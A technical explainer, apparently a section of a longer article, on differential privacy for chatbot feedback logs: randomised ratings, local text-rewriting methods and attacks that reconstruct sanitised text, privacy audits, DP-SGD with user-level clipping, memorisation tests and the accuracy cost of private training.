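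If the phone randomises the rating first and the company then trains the model to imitate whichever response the randomised rating favours, the privacy guarantee still holds by the post-processing rule, as *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* notes. An app that uploaded a conversation only after a thumbs up would break the guarantee, because the conversation's presence in the log would reveal the rating.

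Jiang and colleagues propose imitating both responses equally, with the loss

L = −½ · [ log π(y⁺|x) + log π(y⁻|x) ]

Swapping the preferred response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so the model learns nothing about the rating at this stage. It still learns the format and subject matter of the data, which the paper describes as the main purpose of this stage.

The change exposes more of Ingrid's text. Imitating only her preferred response would train the model on the second draft, which omits her phone number. Imitating both responses also trains it on the first draft, which includes the number. Jiang and colleagues avoid this conflict by assuming that the text is public.

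### When the prompts are public

This assumption fits the research datasets that Chowdhury and colleagues consider, where a hired annotator contributes only an opinion. Protecting the text as well would add noise to hide data that anyone can already download.

The survey data used by Qi and colleagues is a particularly good fit because everyone gets the same questions and only the answers are private.

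*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the prompt, the responses and the preference may all be sensitive. It therefore protects the whole record, but only when training the reward model. This would cover Ingrid's entry in the reward model's training data. If the company then reused her prompt for reinforcement learning, it would be using the raw text, and that step would need its own protection.

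The second view is much more convincing for feedback logs. Jiang and colleagues say preferences need protecting in healthcare, finance and legal assistance, where users' prompts are also likely to be private. Responses can be sensitive too, although Jiang and colleagues argue that they usually aren't because a model wrote them. A model can copy a name and phone number from the prompt, as it did in Ingrid's first draft.

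Prompts can still be private when the annotators are paid. Randomising the ratings of Meta's paid annotators, for example, would protect the annotators' opinions but not the users' words.

A company could ensure that only the ratings are private by asking users to compare answers to prepared, public questions. Randomised response would then protect everything each user contributed. But the company would learn less about what people ask in private, such as how to describe a drug's side effects to a clinic, and for many companies that information is probably the main value of a feedback log.

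### Predicting a rating the model has never seen

Randomising the ratings works well against memorisation of the ratings themselves. Jiang and colleagues tested this with an attacker who has both responses and uses the trained model's scores to guess which one the user preferred. Some guesses are correct because of general knowledge of what people like. To exclude these, they measured how much preference training improved accuracy on training pairs and subtracted the improvement on unseen pairs. For example, if accuracy rose from 50% to 75% on training pairs and from 50% to 65% on unseen pairs, the memorisation advantage would be 10 percentage points.

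| Dataset | Ordinary DPO | Randomised response, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH, conversations with an assistant | 9.76 points | 0.17 points |
| TL;DR, summaries of Reddit posts | 7.36 points | 0.55 points |
| UltraFeedback, instructions and answers | 9.58 points | 0.87 points |

When the ratings were randomised, the attacker gained almost nothing from a pair having been in the training data. The test deliberately subtracts the correct guesses the attacker could make even if the pair had not been in the training data, and there can be many of these. In the film-review experiment by Feng and colleagues, the DPO model could tell preferred from rejected responses with over 90% accuracy after a fifth of one pass through the data, before it had trained on most of the pairs.

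*SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, uses the counterfactual test to distinguish these cases. If a model trained without someone's record predicts a missing detail of it just as well, the original model may have learned only a general pattern.

The earlier prediction of Ingrid's thumbs down from other users' ratings is an example of this. It could still harm her if the rating revealed a political or religious belief. Even a guarantee covering everything she sent would not prevent the prediction, because it barely depends on her data.

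## Randomising the text itself

Ingrid's phone could also randomise her words before sending them. This is difficult because local differential privacy must hold for any two possible inputs, so a message about shaking hands has to produce nearly the same distribution of outputs as a recipe or a page of computer code.

Randomising text only helps if the company does not already have it. A chatbot on the company's servers needs the original message to answer it, so randomising the logged copy protects Ingrid only if the company deletes the original or the chatbot runs on her phone. The phone would also have to randomise the first draft, which repeats her name and number.

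### How much a privacy budget lets through

Suppose the collector knows that Ingrid wrote one of N equally likely messages, sees the randomised version, and guesses which one it was. Let P be the chance that the guess is right.

If she wrote message x, the collector guesses x with some probability. If she wrote a different message, the collector still guesses x at least e^(−ε) times as often, because the guess depends only on the private output. There are N − 1 different messages for which guessing x would be a mistake. Averaged over all the messages, this gives

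1 − P ≥ (N − 1) · e^(−ε) · P

which rearranges to

P ≤ e^ε / (e^ε + N − 1)

*Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this inequality that also allows for δ. K-ary randomised response reaches the limit, so no other method can deliver messages more reliably for the same ε.

| What the collector tries to recover | Equally likely possibilities | Highest chance at ε = 1 | Highest chance at ε = 10 | ε needed for a 99% chance |
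|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yes/no diagnosis | 2 | 73% | 99.995% | 4.6 |
| One drug from a list | 1,000 | 0.27% | 96% | 11.5 |
| A random ten-digit number | 10 billion | 3 in 10 billion | 2 in a million | 27.6 |
| A message carrying 200 bits | about 10^60 | practically zero | practically zero | 143 |

At ε = 10, the collector has almost no chance of recovering a random phone number like Ingrid's, but could learn a yes/no fact, such as a diagnosis or whether she takes lithium, almost with certainty.

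The last row corresponds to a short message. In *DP-BART for Privatized Text Rewriting under Local Differential Privacy*, Igamberdiev and Habernal (2023) point out that 20 words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 1,000 make 10^60 combinations, or about 200 bits. Such a message has a 50% chance of arriving unchanged only when ε is near 139.

In general, a budget of ε can reliably carry about 1.44ε bits, which is 14 bits at ε = 10. That is enough to pick one of about 22,000 topics from a list, but not to describe what Ingrid's first draft left out. A budget small enough to stop the collector from recovering her whole message also removes most of its content.

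The limit assumes that the collector starts out considering every message equally likely. Real messages are not equally likely, and someone who already suspects that Ingrid takes lithium needs much less information to confirm it.

A model can memorise the randomised text word for word without weakening the guarantee, because of the post-processing rule. In practice, Ingrid's protection depends on how much of her message the randomised text still contains.

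### Replacing one word at a time

Many methods avoid the strict requirement by using a weaker definition called metric differential privacy, in which the protection depends on how similar two inputs are. For words x and x′ at a distance d(x, x′), it requires

Pr(M(x) = z) ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr(M(x′) = z)

The distance usually comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar meanings lie close together. Suppose "lithium" is at distance 1 from the name of another psychiatric drug and 8 from "football". At ε = 1, the output can shift the odds between the two drugs by a factor of at most 2.7, but between lithium and football by a factor of nearly 3,000. The collector may learn that Ingrid mentioned a psychiatric drug without being sure which one.

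*The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (Meisenbacher, Klymenko and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to randomise a word. One adds random noise to the word's embedding and sends the word nearest to the result. The other, used by a method called SanText, draws a replacement at random from a set of candidates, with similar words more likely to be chosen. An improved version, SanText+, uses frequency statistics to identify the most sensitive words and replaces only those.

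Short candidate lists keep the text readable but reveal more about the original word. If "lithium" can only become one of 20 related drugs, the collector can narrow the original down to the words that could have produced the drug it received. With 20 equally likely candidates and an ε of 4, the collector can recover the original up to 74% of the time.

These methods also choose each replacement without regard to the rest of the sentence, so the result is often ungrammatical. It has the same number of words as the original, and the unchanged words provide clues to those that were replaced.

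### Adding noise to an encoded sentence

Another approach randomises the sentence as a whole. DP-BART, the system that Igamberdiev and Habernal built on a language model called BART, works in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the message into a long list of numbers.
2. The system clips each number to a fixed range, from −C to C.
3. It adds random noise to every number.
4. A decoder writes a new message from the noisy list.

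Clipping limits how far apart the encodings of two messages can be. If each encoding has n numbers, the distance is at most 2C√n, and the noise must be proportional to this maximum. BART uses 768 numbers for each token, so the encoding of a 20-token message has 15,360 numbers. With C = 0.1, the maximum distance is about 24.8.

To reduce the noise, Igamberdiev and Habernal set roughly three quarters of the numbers to zero and retrained the model on public text to compensate. This left 3,640 numbers and cut the largest distance to 12.1, which halved the noise. The system had clipped each number to 0.1, but even at ε = 500 the noise on each was typically several times larger than that. They then trained the decoder further on noisy encodings to handle the noise better.

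An earlier system, ADePT, has a similar design but scales the whole list down to a fixed length. It calculated the Laplace noise using a distance of 2C, when the correct figure for a list of n numbers is 2C√n. The noise was therefore too small, by a factor of 32 for 1,024 numbers, and the published system did not satisfy differential privacy.

ADePT also had a memorisation problem, because its encoder and decoder were trained without noise on the texts that the system would later rewrite. The model memorised many of these texts, and adding noise during rewriting did not fix this. Igamberdiev and Habernal corrected the noise calculation and trained their version of ADePT on public text instead.

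### Sampling a paraphrase

A language model can also randomise text by paraphrasing it. For each token, the model scores every candidate and chooses one with probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the candidate's score and T is the temperature. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common.

Suppose the phone clips the scores to a range of width Δ. Replacing Ingrid's message with any other message can then change each score by at most Δ. This changes e^(u/T) for the chosen token by a factor of at most e^(Δ/T), and it changes the sum over all the candidates by at most the same factor. The probability of choosing a given token therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(2Δ/T), so each token costs

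ε = 2Δ/T

DP-Paraphrase applies this rule to a small language model trained to paraphrase, and DP-Prompt applies it to a general model prompted to paraphrase. *DP-MLM* (Meisenbacher, Chevli and colleagues, 2024) uses a model trained to fill in missing words. It hides one word at a time, gives the model the original sentence and the partly rewritten one as input, and samples a replacement. In the paper's example, "The cat sat on the mat" becomes "The kitten slept on the pillow."

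Their software leaves common words such as "the" and "my" unchanged and keeps the number of words the same. Because messages that differ in length or in their common words are easy to tell apart, the guarantee can cover only messages that match in both. An extended version adds and deletes words at random, which in the worst case doubles the total privacy budget.

### Adding up the words

Under basic composition, the privacy budget for a message is the sum of the budgets for its words, so a 50-word message at ε = 10 per word has a total ε of 500.

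Fifty words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 make 10^200 possible messages. With ε = 10 per word, the total is ε = 500. Since e^500 is about 10^217, the limit on the probability of exact recovery is practically 100%, so the phone could send the whole message unchanged almost every time and still meet the guarantee. If the phone used k-ary randomised response on each word, about 69% of the words would arrive unchanged, and a reader could often work out the rest from context. Splitting a total of ε = 1 across the 50 words, like splitting it across 50 ratings, would leave ε = 0.02 per word, and almost none of the original words would survive.

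The privacy budgets of separate messages add up too. Igamberdiev and Habernal suggest avoiding this by joining all of a person's texts into one document, but a phone cannot include messages that Ingrid has not written yet.

A secret becomes easier to recover each time she mentions it. Suppose her phone randomises the name of her drug among 1,000 possibilities at ε = 5. It sends the true name about 13% of the time, so a single message reveals little. But across 50 messages, lithium would appear about six times and other drugs would rarely appear more than twice, so the collector could pick the most common name.

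### One sentence through six methods

Li and colleagues compared six methods on the same texts. One of the texts was a short review in which a customer said a product had helped and asked the company not to share their name or e-mail address.

| Method | What ε applies to | Output at ε = 1,000 | Output at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADePT | The sentence | "sues run barcelona because now provided 80…" | "more growing app" |
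| DP-BART | The sentence | "Click here to view the latest edition…" | Nothing |
| DP-Paraphrase | Each token | "Helen I Democratic People helm the White House…" | Unrelated phrases |
| DP-Prompt | Each token | The original, with some capital letters changed | Random words and fragments |
| DP-MLM | Each token | "I ve only considered it once and it acted!…" | "Fascinated enges only surprised it once and it ant!…" |
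| DP-ST | Each subject–verb–object group | "I have used it." | "I am being used by Asos." |

DP-ST breaks the text into short statements, replaces each with one from a public collection, and has a language model join the results into sentences.

The same ε can therefore protect text to very different degrees, depending on the method. At ε = 1,000, DP-Prompt returned the customer's words almost exactly, while DP-BART lost them completely. DP-Prompt also returned another review unchanged at ε = 250, including its mention of a user name and e-mail address. If it did the same with Ingrid's message, the company would receive her phone number and could train on it.

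Part of the difference comes from whether ε is measured per token or per sentence. An ε of 1,000 per token adds up to 20,000 over 20 tokens, whereas DP-BART's ε covers the whole sentence. But DP-Paraphrase's ε is also per token, and its output had nothing to do with the review.

### Recovering the original words

Where a method replaces words separately, an attacker can try to reverse the replacements. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, worked out the best strategy. For a received word y, the attacker picks the original word x that maximises

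Pr(y | x) · Pr(x) · Pr(context | x, y)

The first factor is the chance that the method would turn x into y, which is usually public. The second is how common x is, and the third is how well x fits the surrounding words, which the method may also have replaced. The attacker needs a sample of similar text to estimate the last two. Tong and colleagues used 1,000 sentences and trained a small language model to judge the context.

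The attack recovered about half of the sensitive words in film reviews that CusText+, a word-replacement method, had processed at ε = 4 per word. The researchers estimated that an attacker who knew all the probabilities exactly would do only slightly better. In another test on film reviews, at ε = 2, using the context raised the best achievable success rate by 30%. The researchers also recovered personal names from Yelp reviews, again with more success than earlier attacks.

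Large language models can also try to restore the original text without special training. In a 2025 study, Meisenbacher and colleagues gave four models three examples of original and randomised texts and asked them to restore the rest. They tested SanText and three other word-replacement methods on Yelp reviews, posts from a mental health forum and e-mails from the energy company Enron.

The models recovered a good deal of the meaning. For mental health posts randomised with SanText at an average of ε = 1 per word, GPT-4o mini raised similarity to the original from 0.45 to 0.68, where 1 means the same meaning. The posts averaged about 305 words, so the total budget averaged ε = 304 per post. Some of the improvement may come from the model's general knowledge of what people write on such forums, and a higher score doesn't mean that every name or drug is right.

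Restoring the text had mixed effects on how easily authors could be identified. An attacker trained on ordinary Enron e-mails identified the author of 38% of the original e-mails, 7% of the SanText versions, and 18% of those versions after GPT-4o mini had restored them. But restoring Yelp reviews that had been randomised by adding noise to the word embeddings made their authors harder to identify. The success rate of an attacker trained on similarly processed reviews fell from 74% to 26%. This is probably because the language model restored the meaning in its own style and removed traces of the author's.

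None of these attacks breaks the formal guarantee, because restoring the text is post-processing. With a total budget of 304, the guarantee already allowed the randomised text to reveal a great deal.

Another risk is that a language model that has seen the raw text elsewhere could help recover it from the randomised version. *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models* (Pang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that models can link a randomised text to the matching private text in their training data when an attacker gives them sample pairs of private and randomised text. A company that trained a model on the original log could therefore undo some of the protection of a randomised copy.

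### Training on rewritten text

Researchers have mostly tested the usefulness of rewritten text by training classifiers on it. In 2024, Meisenbacher and colleagues tested DP-MLM by rewriting film reviews and training a model to tell positive from negative, a task on which random guessing would be right about half the time.

| ε per token | Accuracy with DP-MLM | Accuracy with DP-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
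| 10 | 68.5% | 50.9% |
| 25 | 76.5% | 52.5% |
| 50 | 84.1% | 70.8% |
| 100 | 86.2% | 83.7% |
| 250 | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| Original text | 95.7% | 95.7% |

DP-MLM did better at small budgets, although a 20-token review at ε = 10 per token has a total budget of ε = 200. Performance fell more on tasks that depended on finer distinctions. On a test of how closely two sentences agree in meaning, the correlation with human scores fell from about 0.85 with the original text to 0.06 at ε = 10, and was only 0.61 at ε = 250.

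Igamberdiev and Habernal tested DP-BART on voice-assistant requests that a classifier had to sort into seven types. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false matches. The classifier scored 0.98 with the original requests. At ε = 500, it scored 0.65 with the best version of DP-BART and below 0.15 with ADePT.

More data helped only to a limited extent. With about two million Amazon reviews, the best version of DP-BART scored 0.82 at telling good reviews from bad ones when ε = 250, but only 0.33 when ε = 100, the score a classifier would get by always giving the same answer. Results on medicine reviews, the dataset closest to Ingrid's message, were poor at every privacy budget tested.

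Igamberdiev and Habernal call the guarantee at ε = 250 very weak, since it allows probabilities to differ by a factor of e^250, and they consider even their lowest budgets too high for real use. They expect usefulness to suffer at more reasonable values such as ε = 1. Their system also cut each text to 20 tokens, so Ingrid's message would end before she asked for anything.

Whether a review is positive or negative is a single bit, which a phone could report directly with a far smaller privacy budget. Fine-tuning a chatbot requires much more information, because the model has to learn which response suits which prompt. Ingrid's preference for the second draft makes sense only if the prompt still mentions both lithium and the shaking. None of these experiments trained a model to write responses, but the classifier results suggest that doing so with randomised text would be considerably harder.

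### What audits can show

Defenders of text rewriting can reply that ε overstates the real leak, because it is a worst-case upper limit and adding up the budgets assumes that every word reveals as much as it could. DP-BART's output at ε = 1,000 does look much more private than a factor of e^1,000 would suggest.

Li and colleagues tested this with an audit. They gave an attacker a rewritten text and two possible originals, and asked which was the true one. The attacker was either a language model or a program that compared embeddings. If the attacker is right with probability p, the leak corresponds to an ε of at least

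ln( p / (1 − p) )

This is the limit on exact recovery with N = 2, solved for ε. To allow for chance, the researchers used a cautious estimate of p from 10,000 trials.

When the attacker saw only the rewritten text, ADePT and DP-BART had close to zero measured leakage, even at stated privacy budgets of 1,000 or more. The other four methods leaked substantially more. But ADePT and DP-BART also reduced the text's usefulness the most, so they limited leakage by sacrificing content the company wanted.

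The audit then compared the encodings (lists of numbers) inside ADePT and DP-BART before and after noise was added. The attacker succeeded more often as ε rose, eventually almost every time. The noisy encodings still contained a lot of information about the original text that the decoder did not reproduce. DP-BART's output text leaked less at ε = 2,500 than at ε = 1,000, because with less noise the decoder often produced stock phrases such as "The following is a rush transcript." A company that used a better decoder might get more useful text, but it could also leak more at the same ε.

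An audit can prove that a method leaks at least a certain amount, but not that it leaks no more. In the 2024 tests of DP-MLM at ε = 10 per token, attackers tried to identify who wrote each rewritten Yelp review from ten candidates. An attacker trained on ordinary reviews scored 14%, while one trained on rewritten reviews scored 62%, compared with 87% for the original text. An audit that used only the first attacker would have greatly understated the leakage.

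Meisenbacher and Matthes (2024), in *Just Rewrite It Again*, show that measured leakage can also change while the privacy guarantee stays the same. They trained a model to rewrite randomised text fluently, and had users apply it before sending anything. The rewriting often brought the text closer to its original meaning, yet on average made it harder for attackers to infer facts about the writer.

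The number of trials limits what an audit can measure. Even if the attacker is right all 10,000 times, the measured ε cannot exceed about 7.5 in the two-candidate test, so this audit cannot distinguish a true ε of 10 from one of 1,000. The audit also averages over many texts and mostly compares very different messages. An attacker could do badly on average and still recover the phone number from Ingrid's message.

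### Rewriting without a formal guarantee

A company could give up the formal guarantee and have a language model remove the identifying details. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026), using 5,000 invented medical records. They added 100 more records, each containing a made-up drug name, and repeated these between 1 and 64 times. They then fine-tuned models on the records and measured how readily the models predicted these names.

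Removing names, addresses and other standard identifiers gave little protection. Models trained on these records learned the drug names about as well as models trained on the raw text, because the filter did not classify an unusual drug as personal information. An ordinary paraphrase that preserved every medical fact also kept the drug name. Telling the rewriting model to replace any rare or distinctive detail with a plausible alternative worked much better. With GPT-5.5 doing the rewriting, the trained models showed little sign of learning the names, even those repeated 64 times.

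The fine-tuned models also predicted new medical records nearly as well as those trained on the raw text. This is far better than any of the formally private methods achieved, but rewriting provides no mathematical limit on what the rewriting model might miss. Larger rewriting models generally protected the secrets better than small ones, which is a disadvantage if the rewriting is done on a phone. If the company runs the large model on its own servers, it has to see Ingrid's original message.

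Replacing distinctive details can also remove the reason for the feedback. If the rewritten message names a drug that does not cause shaking, Ingrid's thumbs down no longer makes sense, and a model trained on it would learn incorrectly when to warn someone.

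## Noise added during training by a trusted collector (DP-SGD)

A company can also leave the log unchanged and limit what a model repeats from it by training with DP-SGD. This is a private version of stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that trains most neural networks. At each step, ordinary training computes how each example in a small batch would change the model's parameters, then applies the average change.

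### One step of training

Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, set out the private version for text. In one step, the collector does the following:

1. It draws a random batch in which every example has the same small chance of appearing.
2. It computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each example in the batch.
3. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C. This is called clipping.
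4. It adds up the clipped gradients.
5. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum.
6. It divides by the batch size B and moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss.
7. It adds the privacy loss of the step to a running total. In practice, a program does this calculation in advance and finds the σ that keeps the whole run within budget.

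With θ for the parameters and η for the learning rate, steps 3 to 6 are

ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C)

θ_new = θ − (η/B) · ( Σ ḡᵢ + N(0, σ²C²I) )

If the company trains with DPO, the gradient for Ingrid's pair depends on her prompt, both drafts and her rating. If this gradient has length 5 and C is 1, the collector divides it by 5. This clipping ensures that, whatever she wrote, adding or removing her pair changes the sum by at most 1. The noise in the sum makes a change of that size hard to detect, which protects both the text and the rating.

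The random draw in the first step provides much of the privacy. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained Google's billion-parameter language model of that name from scratch with DP-SGD, taking 100,000 steps at σ = 0.61 for a total ε of at most 2. At that σ, a single step would have an ε of about 11 if an observer knew that a particular sequence was in the batch. But each batch held about 518,000 sequences out of roughly 13 billion, so any one sequence had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being there.

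This calculation holds only if the batches are random. Many researchers shuffle the data and work through it in fixed-size batches, but calculate ε as if they had drawn each batch independently. Charles, Ganesh and colleagues did this in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (2024), and warn that the true privacy loss can be higher. They consider the shortcut acceptable for comparing algorithms but not for reporting a guarantee on sensitive data.

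### Clipping by user

The algorithm above protects one entry in the log. If Ingrid mentions lithium in 50 entries, each can move the model by the permitted amount, and together they can move it much further.

One remedy is to keep at most k entries per user, clip each entry as before, and add more noise. If one entry has an (ε, δ) guarantee, the general rule for groups gives k entries a guarantee with ε multiplied by k and δ multiplied by (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). For ten entries at ε = 1, ε becomes 10 and δ becomes about 12,800 times larger. Charles and colleagues worked out the exact privacy loss for DP-SGD. In the settings they plotted, ε grew almost in proportion to k, whereas the ε from the older general-purpose conversion grew exponentially.

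The other remedy is to clip each user's average gradient instead. The collector draws a random batch of users, averages the gradients of up to k entries from each, clips each average to length C, and adds noise to the sum. However many entries Ingrid has, she can move the sum by at most C. This protects everything she contributed, including the fact that she gave feedback at all. The gradients of varied entries also partly cancel in the average, so the collector can use a smaller C and add less noise.

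Google researchers compared clipping by user with clipping by entry on Stack Overflow posts and news articles, using a model with 350 million parameters. Clipping by user usually worked better, and both methods improved on the model before fine-tuning (Ganesh and Charles, 2025, *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*). For clipping by entry, the median number of entries per user was a good choice for k, the cap on each user's entries, but this cap discards much of what heavy users write. In the Enron e-mails that Chua and colleagues used, the median sender had two messages and the busiest had 5,049.

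### The chance of repeating a phone number

Suppose Ingrid had typed her number in full, with the area code. A model trained without her entries would produce the right ten digits by luck, with a chance of about 10⁻¹⁰. If the company trains with a user-level guarantee of ε = 8, including her entries can raise this chance to at most

e⁸ · 10⁻¹⁰ + δ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷ + δ

An ε of 8 barely protects a single rating, but it can still protect a random ten-digit number. An attacker has a one in ten billion chance of guessing such a number, and a correct guess remains very unlikely even if that chance increases by a factor of about 3,000.

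However, a patient stranger could collect a million answers. Without her data, the chance that at least one is a lucky hit is about 10⁻⁴, so the upper limit with her data is about 30% plus δ. At ε = 3, it would be 0.2% plus δ. Restricting how often people can query the model therefore matters too, though this is separate from differential privacy.

For a single answer, δ is often the larger term. A common choice is δ = 10⁻⁵, which makes the limit about 1.03 × 10⁻⁵. Nearly all of that comes from δ, so reducing ε from 8 to 1 would hardly change it. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual advice that δ should be well below 1/n for n individuals. A procedure that picks one of n records at random and publishes it in full always exposes somebody, yet it satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, because changing one record affects the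 output with probability 1/n.

DP-SGD doesn't fail in this way. One training run satisfies a curve of (ε, δ) pairs, with a smaller δ for each larger ε. If a run uses every user's data at every step and just meets ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the full curve for Gaussian noise limits the chance of emitting Ingrid's number to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, about an eighth of the limit from that pair alone. A company making claims about rare secrets should therefore publish the curve, or at least choose a very small δ, such as VaultGemma's 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

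All these limits compare training with Ingrid to training without her. If her sister also typed the number into the chatbot, a model trained without Ingrid might still have memorised it. When two users type the same number at ε = 8, the factor becomes e¹⁶, or about 9 million, and δ grows about 3,000-fold. With three users, the factor exceeds ten billion and the limit disappears. This weaker protection for shared text is partly intended, since a model should learn what many people write. But the algorithm cannot distinguish a common phrase from a family's address or a rumour about one person that a whole school repeats.

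Duplicated text weakens a record-level guarantee in the same way. VaultGemma's unit of privacy is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and repeated sequences count as separate units. A document could appear up to seven times in the training mixture, and with seven copies the factor rises from e² (about 7) to e¹⁴ (about 1.2 million).

### Why noisy gradients need a trusted collector

Ingrid's phone could compute the gradient, clip it, and add the noise before sending it. The company would then never see her text or her exact gradient. But if 10,000 users each add noise of standard deviation σC, the noise in their average has standard deviation σC/√10,000, or σC/100. A trusted collector adds that noise only once, to the whole sum, so dividing by 10,000 reduces it to σC/10,000. The average from the phones is therefore 100 times noisier. To match the collector's precision, the company would need 100 million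 phones.

Even this comparison understates the disadvantage of adding noise on the phones. Local differential privacy has to hide the difference between any two gradients, which can point in opposite directions, so each phone may need twice as much noise. The company also sees which phones report, so the phones don't get the extra privacy that secret sampling provides.

Adding up a model's parameters makes the problem clearer. The average of the clipped gradients has length at most C, while the noise affects every parameter separately. With d parameters, its typical length grows with √d. These are the lengths for 10,000 users and σ = 1:

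| Numbers in the gradient (d) | Noise added once by the collector | Noise added on each phone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 C | 0.01 C |
| 4,000 | 0.006 C | 0.6 C |
| 1 million | 0.1 C | 10 C |
| 1 billion | 3.2 C | 316 C |

In general, for vectors of length at most C and moderate ε, the noise needed for each entry is proportional to C/ε. Leaving out a factor that depends on δ, the squared error from privacy is

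dC²/(n²ε²) with a trusted collector, and dC²/(nε²) with local noise.

The ratio is n for the squared error and √n for the length of the error, whatever the value of d. But d does affect how many users the company needs before the signal exceeds the noise, which is about √d/ε with a trusted collector and d/ε² without one. For a million parameters at ε = 1, each step needs about a thousand users with a trusted collector and a million without one. When ε is small, known lower bounds rule out any local method with a better dependence on d and n. A rating has d = 1, so phones can randomise it with little loss of accuracy.

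Even with a trusted collector, training a large model requires very large batches or fewer trained parameters to keep the noise small. Training all one billion parameters on batches of 10,000 would leave noise about three times as long as the largest possible signal. VaultGemma's batches of 518,000 sequences reduce it to about 0.04 C. Developers who fine-tune usually reduce d instead, by freezing the model and training small added matrices (LoRA). These noise lengths describe a single update rather than the final model, because the noise partly cancels over many steps.

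### Tests for memorised text

*Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) describes the protection that DP-SGD gives language models in practice as still unclear, especially across different ways of fine-tuning. The oldest test plants a secret, called a canary, in the training data and checks how readily the trained model produces it. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, explains a common score, exposure. The tester ranks every possible secret of the same format by how likely the model finds it, then calculates

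exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

A ten-digit number has an exposure of about 33 if the model ranks it first out of ten billion, and 1 if it falls in the middle of the ranking. In an early experiment on Yelp reviews, summarised in *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 models trained without privacy reproduced the planted secrets 80% of the time. The survey describes DP-SGD's protection as effective and reports that classifiers trained on reviews written by the largest private model were almost as accurate as those trained on reviews from its non-private counterpart.

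Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma on about a million passages from its training data. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each and checked whether it continued with the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. They detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without privacy showed some. This is consistent with the privacy guarantee, though a test of 50-token continuations could miss a case where the model memorised only a phone number.

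VaultGemma's protection covers its original training, but a company that starts from an ordinary model and uses DP-SGD only for fine-tuning protects only the feedback log. If Ingrid once posted her number on a public forum, the model may already have memorised it, and fine-tuning with DP-SGD will not remove it.

In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, Catal, Rani and Gall (2025) fine-tuned six code models on recent Python projects at ε = 0.1, 1 and 10. They prompted each model with the first halves of 3,000 training snippets and counted both close and exact matches. At ε = 10, memorisation fell by about 100% for import statements, 70% for software licences and 20% for control-flow code, such as loops and conditions. The stricter budgets reduced memorisation slightly further, but the differences between the three budgets were not statistically significant.

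Licences were still the most memorised type of text. The guarantee covered one snippet at a time, so it was weaker for licence text, which is repeated across many projects. Catal and colleagues also set δ to 1/n, which was at least about 1 in 10,000 because their training data were small. Even at ε = 0.1, a δ that large would make up almost all of the formal limit on the chance of extracting a ten-digit secret.

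The results for personal data are less consistent. Szep and colleagues also applied DP-SGD to the German hospital summaries, with a budget of ε = 6 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The table shows how often each model gave the correct name in the earlier name-completion test. For the last column, the researchers first fine-tuned without noise, then used DPO to teach the model to mask personal details.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | DP-SGD | Ordinary, then DPO |
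|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 | 91 | 30 | 31 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40 | 57 | 23 | 26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 48 | 50 | 3 |

DP-SGD helped the two smaller models but not the largest. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in another test, where the researchers drew 32 random answers per prompt from the smallest model. The model gave 1,109 correct names after DP-SGD and 849 after ordinary fine-tuning.

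Szep and colleagues call DP-SGD unstable to train. It often needed larger batches, higher learning rates and longer training, and some models produced repetitive text. But when they retrained the smallest model with different random seeds, DP-SGD gave some of the most consistent results. It averaged 27 correct names, with a standard deviation of 5.5. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 46, with a standard deviation of 26, so the 91 in the table was an unusually bad run. They conclude from the repeated runs that DP-SGD is the most stable of the methods. Both statements can be true if settings that work are hard to find but give steady results once found.

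These counts are consistent with the guarantee, because DP-SGD limits only what training on a record adds, and the 8B model could already give many correct names before it had seen any of the summaries. The guarantee also covered only one training example at a time, and names recur across summaries. DPO was far more effective on the largest model, but it guarantees no limit on what a different attack might recover.

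### The loss of quality

Private training makes it harder for a model to learn anything that appears in only a few examples, whether or not it is secret. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on about 240,000 Enron e-mails with a privacy guarantee for each sender. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each point, so lower is better.

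| ε for each sender | Clipping each e-mail | Clipping each sender's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.3 | 35.1 |
| 1 | 33.5 | 33.4 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| 8 | 28.5 | 28.3 |

Without privacy, the model reached 18.6. The choice of algorithm mattered much less than the choice of ε, and even with a large ε, the model lost much of the improvement that fine-tuning could achieve. Chua and colleagues also examined a method that, like AUP-RLHF, adds less noise when users' average gradients are close together. On these data, the averages were about ten times too far apart for it to help.

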